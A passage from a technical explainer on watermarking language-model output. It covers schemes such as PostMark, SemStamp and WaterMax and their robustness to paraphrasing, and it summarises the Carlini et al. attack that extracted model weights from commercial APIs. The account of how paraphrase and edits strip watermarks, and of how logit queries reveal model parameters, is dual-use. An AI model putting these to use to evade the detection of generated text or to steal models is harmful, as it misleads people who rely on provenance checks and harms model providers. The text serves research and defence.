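All three schemes run the model, which is the slow step, only once per token and change only how the resulting list of numbers is used. On Gemma 7B, a public Google model, Dathathri and colleagues measured 15.527 milliseconds per token without a watermark and 15.615 with the 30-round tournament.

| Scheme | Extra time per token |
|---|---|
| Green list | 0.28% |
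| Largest $u^{1/p}$ | 0.26% |
| SynthID-Text, 30 rounds | 0.57% |

Marking takes no more work for a larger model, so its percentage overhead is smaller for larger models. Best-of-four selection, by contrast, adds 300% to the amount of text generated, regardless of model size.

### Why services withhold logits

A service could let its customers do all this themselves by returning logits along with the text, but it has two reasons not to. A rival could train a cheaper model to imitate the probabilities, a practice called distillation. Logits also reveal part of the model itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on commercial services.

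In its last step, a model multiplies an internal list of $h$ numbers by a fixed matrix to get one logit for each token. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but $h$ is only a few thousand. The logits for any prompt are therefore a weighted sum of the same $h$ columns of the matrix. An attacker sends random prompts and collects the lists of logits. After $h$ lists, every new one is a combination of earlier ones, so the attacker can find $h$, a measure of the model's size, by counting the lists collected before this starts. The same calculation recovers the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

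No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned complete logits. Some returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers could reconstruct the complete logits by using the bias to push different tokens to the top in turn. They extracted the full final matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars. They also recovered the internal size of GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost less than 2,000 dollars in queries. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

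This was the first time anyone had extracted exact parameters from such a service, and it gave providers a concrete reason to show outsiders less. The extracted parameters make up only one layer of a very large model and aren't enough to run a copy.

OpenAI's bias setting could not apply a full green list from outside. It accepted at most 300 tokens, while a green list covering half of GPT-4's vocabulary would contain about 50,000. The setting also applied to a whole request, but a green list changes with every token, so the writing-tool company would have to send a separate request for each token.

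### Swapping synonyms

The first substitutes for outsiders left generation alone and edited the finished text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models*, start from a keyed coin flip. They hash each word together with the word before it to get a 0 or a 1, and about half the words in ordinary text get a 1. Their software then goes through the text from the second word on:

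1. If the word's bit is 1, leave it. Also leave names, pronouns, prepositions and other words that rarely have substitutes.
2. Otherwise, ask BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words from their context, for 32 candidates to replace it.
3. Discard candidates that change the meaning too much, judged by the similarity of the words and of the whole sentence.
4. Among those left whose bit is 1, use the one closest in meaning to the original.

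The detector counts ones and computes $z$ as it would for a green list with $\gamma = 0.5$. A fast version counts every word the software could have considered and takes about 0.01 seconds for 200 words. A precise version looks up synonyms again and counts only words with an acceptable substitute, which takes 7.6 seconds. In a sample passage about flocks of birds, marking lowered the fast detector's p-value from 0.99 to 0.034 and the precise detector's from 0.96 to 0.00004.

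The same passage shows how the edits affect the prose. "Locate food" became "locate nutrition", and "thought to have evolved" became "believe to have evolved", which is ungrammatical. "Various species, including birds" became "several species, notably birds", which has a slightly different meaning.

Much of the mark survives light editing. When Yang and colleagues machine-translated half of the text into Chinese and back, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, stayed above 0.75. But replacing half the words with synonyms erased the mark almost completely.

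### Inserting words that fit the subject

*PostMark* (Chang, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) makes the watermark depend on a text's subject, which stays the same when the text is reworded. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The key is a secret table that assigns each word in a vocabulary the embedding of a randomly chosen document.

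To mark a text, the software embeds it and looks up the words whose secret embeddings are most similar. Many of these words are unrelated to the text's subject, so a second filter uses their real embeddings to keep the most relevant ones. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then rewrites the text to include them. The standard setting inserts words equal to 12% of the text's length, or 24 words for a 200-word listing. The model handles long lists badly, so the software passes it ten words at a time, and this listing would take three rounds.

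The detector embeds the text, derives the word list again and measures what share of its words, or close synonyms, are present. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning should produce nearly the same list. This share has no known distribution in unmarked text, unlike a count of keyed bits, so the threshold has to be set from a sample of such text. Dao and colleagues' warning about calibrated thresholds applies here too.

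Chang and colleagues compared PostMark with eight other schemes on 500 texts per setting, then had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase each text one sentence at a time. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for answers to long-form questions, before and after paraphrasing. The entropies in the table are averages per token.

| Scheme | Llama-3-8B, 3.5 bits | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1.3 bits | GPT-4 |
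|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.8% → 25.6% | 85.8% → 19% | needs logits |
| Largest $u^{1/p}$ | 99.8% → 12.4% | 98.4% → 0.6% | needs logits |
| The same rule with a secret sequence | 83% → 41% | 21.1% → 0.6% | needs logits |
| Keyed synonyms | 82.8% → 1.6% | 86.2% → 3% | 99.2% → 0.4% |
| PostMark | 97.8% → 72.5% | 96% → 65.7% | 99.4% → 65% |

Training a model to follow instructions lowers its entropy, which makes the token-level watermarks harder to detect, as the middle column shows. The editing schemes hardly depend on the model's entropy, because a word like "large" has synonyms no matter how likely the model was to write it. After paraphrasing, detection using keyed synonyms is about as good as guessing. PostMark still detects about two thirds of watermarked texts, although papers on later schemes report better results against paraphrasers.

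PostMark is robust, but its marked texts are often longer than the originals, and each requires an embedding and several calls to a large model. The embeddings of the marked texts stay close to those of the originals, with a similarity of about 0.95, and human readers could not reliably pick out the inserted words. But Chang and colleagues found that all the relatively robust watermarks they tested made texts less factually accurate. This is a serious fault in property listings, because if the word list contains "fireplace", the model has to mention one even if the property has none.

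### Rewriting methods since 2025

Researchers are still working on ways to watermark finished text. In 2026, PAN, a workshop series on text forensics, added a competition on robust watermarks for such text, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026).

Fernandez and colleagues studied watermarking text by having a second model rewrite it. The second model can use any of the three token-level rules above. Unlike PostMark, this method gives the company keyed scores with a known distribution and does not force a list of words into the text.

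*Adaptive Co-Serving LLM Watermarking on Modern Inference Engines* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) improves synonym replacement more directly with SWIFT, a system in which the language model that writes the text also proposes the substitutes. The model is instructed to preserve names, times and other facts, which BERT could not do. A keyed tournament like SynthID-Text's then chooses among the proposals. SWIFT processes each finished sentence while the model writes the next. Dang and colleagues report a latency of 0.9 seconds, less than a fifth of SafeSeal's, an earlier substitution method with the next-best quality. They also report that SWIFT's detection accuracy was 99.65%, against 76.65% for SynthID-Text. After attempts to remove the mark, SWIFT's accuracy was up to 97.7%.

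Those accuracies come from a trained classifier, which gives no p-value, and they don't show how SWIFT would perform at a fixed rate of false accusations. The speed depends on using the same model and processor to write and mark the text. The substitution step needs only text, so the supplier of the estate agents' tool could copy it, but the supplier would have to pay for extra requests and wait for the responses.

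## Resampling until the text fits the key, 2023 to 2024

In October 2023, two research groups independently applied Alice's original rule to language models, drawing some text, checking it against the key, and drawing again if it didn't fit. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. It wastes fewer drafts than keeping the best of a fixed number, because the software stops as soon as one fits. If a quarter of drafts fit, the software needs four on average, and each accepted unit supplies $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats of evidence. Best-of-$N$ selection needs ten drafts to supply that much. However, the number of tries each unit will take is unpredictable, and sometimes no draft fits.

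### Spelling out a digital signature

Most watermarks use the same secret key for marking and testing. A hospital that wants to know whether a model wrote a medical summary must therefore send the summary to the model's provider, and a court must trust the provider's test even when the provider is the defendant. Publishing the key would solve both problems but would let anyone mark any text.

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, used a digital signature instead. This is a string of bits that only the holder of a private key can compute from a message, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. With the settings they used for their sample texts, the software works as follows:

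1. Generate ten tokens in the usual way.
2. Hash this opening block and sign the hash with the private key, which gives a signature of 768 bits.
3. Draw the next ten tokens and hash them to get four bits.
4. If these equal the next four bits of the signature, keep the block and move on. If not, draw another ten tokens from the same point.

The detector hashes the blocks of a text to recover the signature, then uses the public key to check the signature against the opening block. It tries every possible starting position because the signature's location isn't known in advance.

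The signature fills 192 blocks, so the marked text is 1,930 tokens long. Each block must match four bits, which happens by chance once in 16 tries, so the model generates about 31,000 tokens to produce the text. As in steganography, each extra bit per block doubles the number of tokens the model must generate for that block. Going from one bit per block to two leaves the total number of generated tokens unchanged, because the text needs half as many blocks. Going from two to four halves the text's length again but doubles the total.

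A valid signature practically never occurs by chance, so this detector needs no threshold and has virtually no false positives. But it needs a complete signature. A 200-token property listing would hold only about a tenth of one, so the detector couldn't show that the listing was watermarked.

The software can also get stuck. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex". If a whole block is that predictable and its hash is wrong, every new draw fails. A 2025 journal version of *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, by Fairoze and colleagues, lets the software give up after a set number of tries and keep the block that came closest. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits so the detector can repair a limited number of these mistakes. Allowing two mistakes lengthened the embedded string from 328 bits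 to 360 and made writing times vary much less. These texts needed roughly 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, depending on the settings.

The scheme hardly changes the model's output when each block has many possible wordings. The hash assigns bit values to the wordings at random, so each value gets close to half of the total probability, and the signature's bits look random too. Fairoze and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo score 250 completions per setting on a 100-point scale. The averages fell between 27 and 40 with and without the watermark, but individual scores varied so much that the test could have detected only a large loss of quality.

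Edits are the scheme's main weakness. Each hash covers the current block of the signature and all earlier ones, so changing a single word scrambles the bits from that point on. The proof guarantees detection only if an unbroken stretch twice as long as a signature survives, which is about 3,900 tokens with the 2023 settings. Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can edit the text freely can easily destroy the mark.

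The hashes are linked to make forgery harder. If they were separate, an attacker could replace one block at a time with different words that hash to the same bits. Linking them forces the attacker to work from front to back, but it doesn't prevent the attack. The signature covers only the opening block, so anyone with the public key can copy that block, read the signature from the genuine text and resample a new continuation to fit it. The proof of unforgeability excludes texts that copy a block from a genuine one. A match therefore shows that the provider signed the opening ten tokens, but not that its model wrote the rest, which limits the match's value as evidence in court.

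Fairoze and colleagues note that an outsider could run the scheme through a model service, but they expect the number of requests to make it too expensive for many uses. With the 2023 settings, one marked text would take about 3,000 requests.

### SemStamp: choosing sentences by their meaning

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed the watermark in *SemStamp* to survive paraphrasing. Their method also resamples until the text fits the key, but it samples a sentence at a time and accepts or rejects each one based on its meaning.

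The method starts with a sentence encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. The encoder was trained further on 8,000 news paragraphs and machine paraphrases of them, so that a sentence's embedding lies closer to that of its paraphrase than to that of an unrelated sentence.

They then cut the space of embeddings with $d$ random planes through the origin. Each plane is defined by a random direction $n_i$ perpendicular to it. A sentence with embedding $v$ gets one bit per plane, which is 1 if $n_i \cdot v > 0$ and 0 otherwise. The $d$ bits together name one of $2^d$ regions. Two sentences with similar meanings usually lie on the same side of every plane and so share a region. The software writes each sentence like this:

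1. Find the region of the previous sentence and use its number to seed a random choice of valid regions, which make up a share $\gamma$ of the total.
2. Ask the model for the next sentence and compute its embedding.
3. Keep the sentence if it lies in a valid region and isn't too close to a border. The cosine between $v$ and each $n_i$, which measures how far the sentence lies from that plane, must exceed 0.02 in absolute value.
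4. Otherwise draw again. After a set number of failures, keep the last draw even if it is invalid.

The encoder and the planes must stay secret. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) treats them, together with a large prime number used in the seed, as the key.

Hou and colleagues used $d = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, so two of the eight regions are valid at each step. Suppose a listing has just reached "The kitchen opens onto a walled garden", which lies in region 101, and this region makes 010 and 110 valid. (The cosines below are invented.)

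| Next sentence | Cosines with the three directions | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstairs there are three bedrooms. | 0.11, −0.07, 0.15 | 101 | blocked |
| A small utility room leads off it. | −0.04, 0.01, −0.09 | 010 | valid, but too near the second plane |
| The station is ten minutes away on foot. | 0.06, 0.08, −0.05 | 110 | kept |

The company publishes the sentence about the station, and region 110 then determines which regions are valid for the next one.

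Hou and colleagues measured an average of 5.26 tries per valid draw without the border rule, because the eight regions are not equally likely. If they were, each draw would have a one-in-four chance of being valid, and the average would be four.

The border rule further increases the number of tries needed, by a large factor. In 768 dimensions, a sentence's cosine with a random direction has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so a sentence clears a margin of 0.02 around one plane about 58% of the time and around all three about 19% of the time. Dividing four tries by 0.19 gives roughly 20. Hou and colleagues report an average of 13.8 tries in one passage and 20.9 in another, and this calculation supports the higher figure.

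### Testing for valid sentences

The detector needs the encoder and the planes but not the language model. It splits the text into sentences, works out which regions were valid for each one, and counts the sentences that fall in a valid region. It then computes $z$ with the formula for green words, using sentences instead of tokens.

An unwatermarked text with twelve scored sentences, or about 200 tokens, should have about three valid sentences by chance. If all twelve are valid, $z$ is 6. To keep false positives below 1%, the detector must require at least eight valid sentences, since seven or more occur by chance 1.4% of the time.

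That allows only four failures, and rewording one sentence can cause two of them. If rewording moves a sentence to another region, that sentence may no longer be valid, and the move also changes which regions are valid for the next sentence. Without the border rule, 72% of paraphrased sentences stayed in their region. If sentences move independently, about 62% of them would still count as valid, and the detector would catch only around half of the twelve-sentence texts. This is why Hou and colleagues use the border rule despite its drawbacks.

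The count is also less random than the formula assumes. Only eight regions can act as seeds, so each key gives a fixed table with eight rows. Neighbouring sentences often share a subject and therefore a region. If the table counts a sentence as valid when it falls in the same region as the one before it, ordinary human writing that sticks to one subject will score too high. Hou and colleagues set their threshold from human-written text, which corrects for this only if the texts tested later resemble that sample.

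### What SemStamp gained in 2023

Hou and colleagues compared SemStamp with the green list on 1,000 texts of 200 tokens, generated by a version of OPT-1.3B fine-tuned to write shorter sentences. Pegasus, Parrot and GPT-3.5 then paraphrased the texts one sentence at a time. In a stronger attack, the paraphraser wrote 10 or 25 versions of each sentence. Among the versions that stayed close in meaning to the original, the attacker kept the one that shared the fewest adjacent word pairs with it.

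The table gives detection rates for news text at 1% false positives.

| Treatment | Green list | SemStamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 93.9% |
| Pegasus | 82.1% | 83.7% |
| Pegasus, fewest shared pairs | 42.7% | 76.7% |
| Parrot | 31.5% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-3.5, fewest shared pairs | 5.9% | 31.3% |

SemStamp was slightly worse than the green list on unedited text, because a dozen sentences provide far fewer chances to insert a signal than 200 tokens do. After paraphrasing by GPT-3.5, it detected twice as many texts as the green list did but still missed two thirds of the paraphrased texts. *PMark* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later reported much higher detection rates for SemStamp, which generated about 1,700 tokens per sentence in those tests.

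Perplexity was 10.20 with SemStamp, 10.02 without a watermark and 12.17 with the green list. But perplexity mainly measures how natural the wording is, and SemStamp interferes with the choice of subject. In one of Hou and colleagues' examples, the prompt is about Boeing working on a successor to Concorde. The unmarked continuation is about supersonic jets, while SemStamp's is about a space elevator. One example from a small model that often drifts off topic is weak evidence, but a listing that changed subject like this would be useless even if it were fluent.

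Hou and colleagues acknowledge that SemStamp can't withstand a paraphraser that rearranges sentences, because the watermark relies on sentence boundaries and order. They also found it less effective when machine-written sentences appear within a much longer human text.

### k-SemStamp: borders that follow the subject matter

A random plane can pass between two sentences that mean nearly the same thing. *k-SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced the planes with clusters. It embedded the sentences of 8,000 paragraphs from one kind of writing, such as news, and used the k-means algorithm to find eight cluster centres. A new sentence belongs to the region of the nearest centre. The border rule requires the sentence to be closer to that centre than to any other by a margin of 0.035 in cosine distance. The choice of valid regions and the test stay the same.

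Most sentences now lie well inside a region, so rewording moves fewer of them across a border. The detection rate rose from 33.9% to 55.5% on news text paraphrased by GPT-3.5, and from 93.9% to 98.1% on unedited news. On book summaries, the software needed 13.3 tries to mark a sentence instead of 20.9, and the border rule rejected 42% of sentences instead of 81%.

However, the clusters have to suit the text. When Hou and colleagues marked book summaries using an encoder and clusters fitted to news, detection after Pegasus paraphrasing fell from 94.1% to 78.2%, below the green list's 89.7%. After Parrot paraphrasing, it fell from 86.3% to 65.5%, still above the green list's 42%. The estate agents' supplier could fit clusters to property listings, but the supplier of a general-purpose chatbot has no single kind of text to fit them to.

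k-SemStamp still depends on sentence order, even with clusters. Its detection rate fell below 10% when Huo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite whole passages and let it merge and reorder sentences.

### Why fixed regions change the text

Resampling can avoid distorting the output. The signature scheme uses a hash to split the possible blocks into groups of nearly equal probability, so it favours none of them. A map of meanings can't split sentences this evenly, because it places sentences with similar meanings close together. This keeps a paraphrase in its region, but it also puts the likely next sentences, which tend to be about the same thing, into a few regions.

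Huo and colleagues worked out the effect, leaving aside the border rule and the limit on tries. Let $q(u)$ be the probability that the model's next sentence falls in region $u$, and $q(S)$ the total for a set $S$ of valid regions. Drawing until a sentence lands in $S$ multiplies the probability of every sentence there by $1/q(S)$ and reduces all others to zero. With $M$ regions, $g$ of them valid, averaging over all possible valid sets multiplies the probability of each sentence in region $u$ by

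$$A(u) = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{g}} \sum_{S \ni u} \frac{1}{q(S)}.$$

Suppose that after the sentence about the kitchen, 65% of the model's continuations fall in one region and 5% in each of the other seven. Two regions are valid, so there are 28 possible pairs. The common region belongs to seven of them, each with a total probability of 0.7. Its factor is therefore $\frac{1}{28} \cdot \frac{7}{0.7} = 0.36$, and its share of the output falls from 65% to 23%. The share of each rare region rises from 5% to 11%, so together the rare regions supply more than three quarters of the published sentences instead of about a third. The average number of tries is nearly eight instead of four.

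Huo and colleagues prove that the distortion vanishes only if all regions are equally likely. Suppose one region is more likely than another. Valid sets that contain both affect them equally. Every valid set that contains the likelier region but not the other has a counterpart with the less likely region in its place. The counterpart has a smaller total probability, so it gives a larger boost. The likelier region therefore always gets the smaller factor.

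This also explains why Hou and colleagues measured 5.26 tries instead of four. The average of $1/q(S)$ equals four only if every valid set has a probability of exactly one quarter, and otherwise it is higher. They repeated the measurement with more planes:

| Planes | Regions | Average tries | Paraphrases that stay in their region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5.26 | 72% |
| 4 | 16 | 4.53 | 67% |
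| 8 | 256 | 4.26 | 51% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 4.14 | 34% |

With many small regions, the differences between them average out, and the number of tries approaches four. But paraphrasing easily moves a sentence out of a small region, so fewer paraphrases keep the watermark. Hou and colleagues chose three planes for robustness, but that choice causes the most distortion.

Averaging over keys also doesn't show what a customer would see. The company uses only one key, so the same six of the eight regions are always blocked after a given sentence. If sentences about bedrooms lie in a blocked region, the tool will almost never mention bedrooms right after that sentence about the kitchen, however often an agent asks for a new version. Huo and colleagues make the same point about repeated questions to a chatbot. *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (2026) calls this loss of variety "semantic narrowing". Its scheme,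 HammingMark, centres the valid region on the previous sentence because the next sentence is usually close to it.

In some contexts, the valid regions contain almost nothing the model would write. If they hold 1% of the probability, a hundred tries all fail 37% of the time. The software then publishes the last draw, which is unmarked, even though the company has paid for a hundred sentences. When a draw succeeds, it is the kind of sentence the model would write only once in a hundred times.

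In tasks with one right answer, such as translation, good drafts mean the same thing and so tend to fall in the same region. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) calls this region collapse. If the region is valid, the software accepts its first draft. If it is blocked, which happens three times in four, the software either finds a bad translation in a valid region or runs out of tries and publishes a good one without a mark. If every draft fell in one region, only a quarter of the published sentences would be valid, the same share as in unmarked text. Clustering makes the collapse worse because it is better at keeping similar sentences together.

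Raising the limit on tries doesn't help, because the borders are still fixed before the model's likely output is known. Huo and colleagues' own scheme, PMark, instead splits each new batch of candidates at its median, so half of them are always valid.

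## WaterMax: keeping the highest-scoring of several drafts, 2024

SemStamp discards sentences until one fits, so the number of discarded sentences can't be known in advance. Generating a fixed number of drafts and keeping the best one makes the amount of computation predictable. In *WaterMax*, Giboulot and Furon (2024) applied this rule to language models without changing the model's weights, logits or temperature. They first choose a detection test that gives any text a p-value, then let the model write several drafts in its usual way and keep the one with the lowest p-value.

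WaterMax can use any test with a valid p-value, including those for the green list and Aaronson's rule. Giboulot and Furon use a simpler score. A keyed hash of each token and the five before it seeds a random number from the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score $s$ of a text is the sum of these numbers. In unmarked text of $L$ tokens, the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{L}$, so the p-value is $\Phi(-s/\sqrt{L})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the standard normal distribution below $x$. A 256-token text that scores 48 is three standard deviations above the mean for unmarked text and has a p-value of 0.0013.

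### One choice among whole texts

The p-value of an unmarked text is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the detector flags p-values below $P_{FA}$, its false positive rate, then each draft has a probability $P_{FA}$ of passing by luck. The watermark fails only if all $n$ drafts miss, so the detection rate is

$$P_D = 1 - (1 - P_{FA})^n.$$

At a false positive rate of 1%, the company needs 69 drafts per text to detect half of its marked texts and about 320 to detect 96%. Giboulot and Furon aim for a false positive rate of one in a million, because checking very large numbers of texts at a higher rate would lead to many false accusations. At their target rate, 96% detection takes about 3.2 million drafts per text, or 1.6 billion generated tokens for a 512-token text.

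A better score wouldn't help, because the formula depends on neither the score nor the length of the text. The same limit on a single choice applied to steganography, and the remedy is again to make more choices.

### Nine chunks with fifteen drafts each

WaterMax therefore divides the text into $N$ chunks. For each chunk, the model writes $n$ drafts that continue the text chosen so far, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. With nine chunks and 15 drafts for each, there are 38 billion possible texts. Giboulot and Furon consider keeping several partial texts at every step, but settle on one. Keeping only one may miss the highest-scoring complete text, but it lets the software output each chunk as soon as the chunk is chosen.

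The detector now has a p-value $p_i$ for each chunk. In unmarked text these are uniform. In marked text each is the smallest of $n$ uniform numbers, which has density $n(1-p)^{n-1}$. The most powerful possible test compares the two densities. The logarithm of their ratio, added up over the chunks, is

$$N \ln n - (n-1)\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i, \qquad x_i = -\ln(1-p_i),$$

so the detector only needs the sum of the $x_i$, and a low sum indicates a watermark.

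For an unmarked chunk, $x_i$ exceeds a value $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, which is the exponential distribution with mean 1. For a marked chunk, the kept draft exceeds $t$ only if all $n$ drafts do, so the probability is $e^{-nt}$ and the mean is $1/n$. The sum of $N$ independent exponential variables follows a gamma distribution. In unmarked text, the sum is at most $\tau$ with probability

$$P_{FA} = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\tau^k e^{-\tau}}{k!},$$

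and the detection rate $P_D$ is the same expression with $n\tau$ in place of $\tau$.

Giboulot and Furon give the example of a 512-token text split into nine chunks of about 57 tokens, with 15 drafts of each chunk. Setting the false-alarm probability $P_{FA}$ to one in a million gives a threshold of $\tau = 0.986$, so $n\tau$ is 14.8 for marked text.

| Sum over nine chunks | Unmarked text | Marked text |
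|---|---|---|
| Average | 9 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of 0.986 or less | one in a million | 96% |

The model writes 135 chunk drafts for this, which use as many tokens as 15 complete texts. Keeping the highest-scoring of 15 complete texts would reach the threshold about once in 67,000 attempts.

### A detector that survives edits

The optimal detector needs the start and end positions of each chunk. If someone adds or deletes a word, every later boundary moves, and the detector computes each later p-value from the end of one chunk and the beginning of the next. Rewriting a single chunk also lowers the detection rate sharply, from 96% to about 35% in the nine-chunk example. A marked chunk adds 0.07 to the sum on average, but a completely rewritten one adds 1, which alone exceeds the threshold of 0.986.

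Giboulot and Furon's robust detector ignores the chunks and simply adds up the scores of all tokens. The best of $n$ chunk scores lies on average $e(n)$ standard deviations above chance, with a variance of $v(n)$ instead of 1. For ten drafts, $e(n)$ is 1.54 and $v(n)$ is 0.34. Over $N$ chunks, the total lies $\sqrt{N}\,e(n)$ standard deviations above chance. The detector flags texts that lie more than $z$ standard deviations above chance, with $z = 4.75$ for one false positive in a million, so its detection rate is roughly

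$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,e(n) - z}{\sqrt{v(n)}}\right).$$

This test is weaker than the optimal one on unedited text, detecting about 80% of texts in the nine-chunk example. The formula also shows the trade-off between chunks and drafts, and the table gives its detection rates at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

| Chunks | 2 drafts each | 4 drafts each | 10 drafts each |
|---|---|---|---|
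| 9 | under 0.1% | 1% | 41% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 18% | 99% |
| 32 | 3% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 64 | 39% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

All the settings in a column generate the same number of tokens, because more chunks means shorter ones. Extra chunks raise the score much more effectively than extra drafts. Quadrupling the number of chunks doubles the expected score, while doubling it by adding drafts would mean going from four per chunk to about 32. But extra chunks take more time, because a processor can write all the drafts of a chunk in parallel but can't start the next chunk until the software has chosen a draft.

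Edits reduce the score gradually. If a share $\alpha$ of the token scores survives, the formula becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\sqrt{N}\,e(n) - z}{\sqrt{1 - \alpha^2\,(1 - v(n))}}\right).$$

It doesn't matter which tokens the editor changes or whether the text gets longer or shorter. However, with a six-token window, replacing one token can change six scores. If an editor replaces 10% of the tokens at random places, only $0.9^6$, or 53%, of the scores survive. With 16 chunks and ten drafts, the formula then gives these detection rates:

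| Tokens replaced | Scores that survive | Detected at one in a million | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 74% | 39% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 5% | 85% |
| 20% | 26% | under 0.1% | 23% |

A company that only wants to find its own listings could use the looser threshold and still detect the mark after a fair amount of editing. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, even light copy-editing would make the mark undetectable in most texts of this kind.

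### Making the drafts differ

These formulas assume two kinds of independence. First, the p-value is valid only if the scores of tokens in an unmarked text are independent. Repeated phrases violate this assumption, as they do for the green list, so WaterMax counts each run of six tokens only once, both when generating text and when testing it.

Giboulot and Furon checked the result by running the detector with each of ten keys on 100,000 Wikipedia entries, and the false positive rates matched the theory. These million tests should produce only about one false positive at the one-in-a-million rate they use, which is too few to confirm that rate. Ten keys are also few, given that Dao and colleagues needed 1,000 to show how much keys can differ.

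The second assumption is that the drafts of a chunk have unrelated scores. If it fails, false positives don't increase, but the watermark gets weaker. For example, a model asked "Who are you?" will begin most of its drafts with "I am", and those words add the same amount to every draft's score. With 16 chunks, if only four of every ten drafts are really different, the detection rate drops from 99% to roughly 18%.

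Hashing the whole chunk would give unrelated scores to any two drafts that differ by one token, but a single edit would then destroy the chunk's score. The window of six tokens is a compromise. If 10% of the tokens were replaced, 73% of the scores would stay the same with a window of three, compared with 53% with a window of six. But shorter runs of tokens recur more often from draft to draft, and Giboulot and Furon found that a window of two gave a weak watermark. They needed a window of at least four for detection close to 100% on unedited text, and only a window of six brought the scores close to the theoretical distribution.

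The window helps least at the start of a chunk, where all drafts follow the same preceding text. WaterMax generates $n$ different openings of $b$ tokens there using beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. The model then completes each opening by ordinary sampling.

A short opening makes the drafts differ sooner but can damage the text. After "The kitchen looks onto a walled", the next word is almost certainly "garden". With $b = 1$, the software would need ten different next words, most of them odd. The next six words can vary much more and still make sense. Giboulot and Furon found that six-token openings improved detection with almost no loss of quality, while shorter ones improved it further but noticeably reduced quality. They recommend six tokens for a practically lossless watermark and four where a small loss is acceptable.

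Beam search departs from letting the model write as usual, because it picks the most likely openings instead of drawing them at random. It also needs the next-token probabilities, so the estate agents' supplier can use beam search only if the model service offers it. Otherwise the supplier has to set $b$ to zero and accept a weaker watermark whenever the drafts begin similarly.

Bahri and Wieting object that WaterMax is not distortion-free even without beam search, and that its theory leaves out the role of entropy. The second objection matters when choosing settings from the table above. According to the formula, 64 chunks are better than 16 for a text of any length, but in a 256-token text each of the 64 chunks would have only four tokens and few plausible alternatives.

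### Tests on articles, book reports and stories

Giboulot and Furon used the writing tasks from the benchmark in *Mark My Words* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023). The tasks call for 100 news stories about two political figures meeting, 100 reports on well-known books and 96 short stories. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta, generated texts of up to 256 tokens. WaterMax used 16 chunks of 16 tokens, with ten drafts for each chunk.

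At a false-positive rate of one in a million, WaterMax detected close to 100% of the unedited texts at every temperature tested. With six-token openings, perplexity was practically the same as without a watermark. Aaronson's rule reached a high detection rate only at high temperatures. The green list with a bonus of 3 raised perplexity much more than WaterMax did, yet was far less detectable.

Results on other models varied with the models' entropy. Both token-level schemes did very badly on Llama-2-7b-chat, which gives many of its tokens a probability near 1, while all the schemes did well on Phi-3-mini, whose output is more varied. WaterMax was close to 100% on both. It works better at low entropy because entropy adds up over a chunk. At half a bit per token, Aaronson's rule has little choice at each token, but a chunk of 16 tokens has eight bits, equivalent to a choice among 256 equally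 likely continuations.

They then applied the benchmark's edits, which include randomly deleting, duplicating and swapping words, replacing words with synonyms, and adding misspellings. At low temperatures, WaterMax was by far the most robust scheme, especially with the summed score. At temperatures of 1.0 and above, Aaronson's scheme withstood some of the edits better. When entropy is high, Aaronson's rule gives some passages extremely low p-values, and a few such passages can be enough to identify a heavily edited text. WaterMax's p-values stay closer to their average because it chooses the best of the same number of drafts for every chunk.

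No scheme survived translation into another language and back, as one would expect with a six-token window. If half of the words come back unchanged at random places, fewer than 2% of the six-token runs do. Piet and colleagues had found the green list much harder to remove this way. In their tests, translation into Russian and back removed the mark from fewer than 20% of texts at all but one temperature. But they allowed a false positive rate of 2% and used texts of up to 1,024 tokens, a stronger bonus and mostly a window of one token.

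Giboulot and Furon gave every scheme a window of six, although Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend two or three for the green list. This probably makes the green list look more fragile in their comparison than it has to be.

Fernandez and colleagues later got much worse results from WaterMax when they used it to rewrite existing text. They had a Llama model with three billion parameters rephrase Dickens passages of about 200 tokens, writing four or eight drafts of each chunk of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. The watermark was hard to detect at every setting, which surprised them. By Giboulot and Furon's formula, a typical passage should score about five standard deviations above chance with 16-token chunks and eight drafts, giving a p-value below one in a million.

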